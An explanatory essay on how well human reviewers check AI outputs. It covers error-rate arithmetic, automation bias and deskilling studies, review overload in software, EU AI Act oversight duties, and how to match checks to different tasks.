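Reviewers need to be good at the system's task only when their job is to catch its errors. An officer who is poor at arithmetic may still be the only person who knows about the lost job. The authority to set values doesn't come from ability, as explained in the argument from authority. Reviewing individual files is a poor way to set them, though. If one officer counts childcare and another doesn't, they will treat similar families differently, so the council should settle the question in its rules.

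It is unfair to hold checkers responsible for an AI system they have little control over. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for the system much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

Pupils following the AILit Framework learn to decide whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output. Each of the four purposes can give a different reason for rejecting an output, so an organisation that records only the rejection can't tell which reason applied.

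### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong on 2% of items, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors but also changes 5% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. The errors she leaves uncorrected make up 0.8% of all items, and the errors she introduces add 4.9% (5% of the 98% that were right). The final error rate is 5.7%, nearly three times what it would be without her review.

She isn't careless. She catches most errors and leaves 95% of correct outputs alone. But there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she has far more chances to do harm than good. The same reviewer would improve a worse system:

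| AI error rate | Errors in 10,000 items before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 450 | 850 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 475 | 675 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 490 | 570 |

Whether review helps depends on the system's error rate (*e*), the share of errors the reviewer corrects (*c*) and the share of correct outputs she wrongly changes (*w*).

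1. Review removes *e* × *c* of the errors and adds (1 − *e*) × *w*.
2. It helps when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*.
3. Adding *e* × *w* to both sides gives *e* × (*c* + *w*) > *w*, so review helps when *e* is greater than *w*/(*c* + *w*).

For this reviewer, the threshold is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. To improve a system with a 2% error rate while still catching 60% of its errors, she must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of its correct outputs. Leaving correct outputs alone can therefore matter more than catching more errors. A colleague who catches only 40% of the errors but spoils just 0.5% of the correct outputs would reduce the final error rate to about 1.7%.

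A manager can apply this test without knowing the system's error rate, by checking how many of a reviewer's changes were right. If most were, the reviewer is reducing errors. The first reviewer changes 610 outputs in 10,000, and 120 of those changes, or about 20%, are right. Nine in ten of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm would have failed a similar test.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In the example, review removes 120 of the system's errors and adds 490 new ones, so review is still worthwhile if each error removed is more than about four times as bad as each error added. Whether the removed errors are that much worse is a value judgement, but they might be if the system's errors leave families without food and the reviewer's errors give grants to households that could have managed without them.

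### How well people catch errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of mistake it causes. People follow wrong advice, and they miss problems the machine didn't flag. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a useful machine, often because it has raised too many false alarms.

Limited attention seems to be a large part of why people skip their own checks. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and military work, which found that people were especially likely to skip them when they had a lot to think about. Language models may make this worse because their fluent explanations make their advice seem more credible.

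The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the screen design and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan showed that incorrect AI advice can mislead even doctors trained to use AI. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with diagnostic advice from GPT-4o. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received only correct advice. Some of the gap may come from lacking correct advice on those three cases rather than following the errors. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

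Other evidence suggests that experiments exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a stranger would commit another crime. Studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none.

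Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced professionals, though experience helps. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

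### Losing practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why good machines make supervision harder. She was writing about factories and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Even highly motivated people, she noted, can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. They also lose skills they no longer use, although the emergencies left to them demand more skill than routine work.

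Bainbridge also noted that when a computer makes decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than a person, the person can't check each decision by repeating it and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in operator training.

It is harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. An officer who reviews 120 recommendations a day will receive two or three wrong ones if the error rate is 2%. At 0.1%, she will receive one about every eight working days, without knowing which day to expect it.

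Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, tested whether doctors get worse at colonoscopies after working with AI. During colonoscopies, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The researchers followed four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to point out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The Decoder reports that 19 experienced doctors carried out all 1,443 of these examinations.

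Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% of those after. This is a fall of six percentage points, and according to HMP Global Learning Network the true figure could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is unlikely to explain it. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune that the result surprised him and that over-reliance on AI might be part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025).

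The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with AI. It also covered only one AI system. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier rate, which suggests that something besides lost practice had changed, such as the workload or the patients.

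Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to point things out. That habit would still be a problem when the system fails, but it would be easier to correct than a lost skill. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and then test everyone without it.

### More output than people can read

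AI also gives people more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product. The company reached its target after ten months, when about 90% of pull requests were labeled as AI-authored.

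| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 100 | 310 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 100 | 150 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number that people commented on rose from 39 to about 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

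The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is some evidence that the company could safely do without much of its human review, or that AI reviewers replaced it adequately. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit its use.

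Hiring more reviewers would not be enough for long if AI output keeps growing faster than the staff. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking which code people no longer read.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains two duties that bear on human checking. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in education, asylum cases and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. The company that provides a system must design it so that overseers can:

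- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation can act on it, though lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities. If two people judge independently and each would accept 40% of false matches, both would accept only 16%. But if each would reject 5% of true matches, at least one of them would reject nearly 10%. The rule therefore suits cases where a false match is much worse than a missed one.

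Article 4 concerns AI literacy. It used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to taking measures that support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. Its preamble cites the burden on smaller companies, and suggests DigComp and the AILit Framework as guides. The same regulation postponed Article 14:

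| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| AI literacy, original version | 2 February 2025 |
| AI literacy, weaker version | 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight in listed areas, such as education and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these oversight dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

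### Do the rules assume too much?

The public policy researcher Ben Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do what such policies expect. In his view, people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so requiring oversight gives false reassurance. It also lets agencies and software companies avoid accountability by blaming the overseer for harm the algorithm causes. Green later added that overseers have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

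Green proposed that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Green wrote before the AI Act became law, but his criticism fits parts of it. Telling someone about automation bias doesn't give them the time or knowledge to overcome it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, add that the provider has the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the organisation using the system controls some causes of the bias, such as workload. A breach of this duty would also be hard to prove, because often nobody knows what the right decision would have been.

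Human oversight still has a reasonable defence. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should be read as demanding measures that actually reduce automation bias, rather than a warning notice. They also suggest that the law may reflect a choice to accept some human error so that humans keep making the decisions. They recognise that this error matters, since overseers who become too suspicious of AI may reject correct outputs and harm the people affected, as the reviewer in the calculation did.

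Overseers do sometimes catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault made a child-welfare tool show staff some wrong risk scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information about the families, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

Green's objection is strongest against the claim that a person will catch a system's errors just by looking at its outputs. It is weaker where the person has facts the system lacks, and it doesn't show that people should give up authority over values. But his demand for evidence applies to all four purposes. An agency that says its staff supply missing facts, for example, should be able to show how often they do.

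### Matching the check to the task

No single check suits every task:

| Kind of task | Suitable check | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs, and code with good tests | A program checks every output | Vet the statement or the tests |
| Many similar items with low stakes | Sampling audit | Examine a random sample closely |
| Fewer, serious cases with a factual answer | Second opinion before seeing the AI's answer | Judge independently, then look again at disagreements |
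| Long or technical work that tests don't cover | AI-assisted review | Verify the faults AI finds and judge the whole |
| Choices that depend on values | Reserved decision | Decide, using AI for forecasts and options |

Machine checking is the best option where it is available, because it can cover everything without fatigue affecting the results. It leaves people a part of the work they can manage, such as vetting the statement that the Riemann proof had to establish.

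A *sampling audit* measures how often a system is wrong. If a random sample of 150 outputs contains no errors, the system's error rate is probably below 2%, because a system with a 2% error rate would produce an error-free sample only about 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 outputs with no errors. Auditors can spend an hour on each sampled item instead of three minutes on every item. But they won't find most individual errors, so audits don't suit decisions that are hard to reverse.

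An audit also needs a reliable standard. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people separately judged 60 outputs from an AI application and agreed on 83.3% of them. That was only about a third of the way from the agreement expected by chance to perfect agreement. Auditors who disagree about one output in six can hardly tell whether a system is wrong 2% or 5% of the time.

Organisations can test their reviewers as well as their systems. Airport security software, for instance, inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether staff notice. Planting known errors among AI outputs would similarly show what share a reviewer catches, and planting outputs known to be correct would show how many she wrongly changes. The planted errors would also give her more to find, which may help her stay alert.

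For serious cases, a person can record her own answer before she sees the AI system's. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among methods that reduce over-reliance. Answering first also keeps her in practice. Explanations are less dependable. They help when they make an answer easy to verify, but otherwise they can increase over-reliance. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so staff may try to avoid those designs.

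A second opinion can help even if it is less accurate than the AI system, as long as disagreements lead to another review and the second opinion doesn't simply replace the system's answer. Suppose the system is right on 98% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and a doctor is right on 90%, with independent errors. The doctor will disagree with 180 of the system's 200 errors and with 980 of its correct answers. If a specialist then reviews those 1,160 cases and gets 95% of them right, 58 will still be wrong. The doctor and the system also share 20 errors, so the total is 78, compared with 200 for the system alone. This process requires the doctor to judge every case in full and the specialist to review more than a tenth of them.

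AI can also help with the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers had raised to be correct. Verifying a specific fault is usually easier than searching a whole paper for one, so checking the faults that AI reports is a good use of a person's time.

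However, using several AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests. In the same study, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. If three reviewers each miss 40% of faults, together they miss 6.4% when their misses are independent, but 40% when they all miss the same ones.

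People who receive AI reviews seem to value them as an addition to human reviews. After a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, 53.9% of survey respondents found the AI reviews useful, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But 49.4% thought the AI had overlooked points that a person would probably have caught.

AI checkers can also be misled in much the way people are. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of such claims also removed some helpful corrections. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

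Where a choice depends on values, people should make the decision themselves instead of approving one the system has made. This takes time, so an organisation has to choose which decisions to reserve for people. If the council handles 120 grant applications a day and its officers can give proper attention to 30, it might let the system approve clear cases and have officers decide every application the system would refuse. Some households would get money they didn't need, but an officer would have considered every application that was refused.
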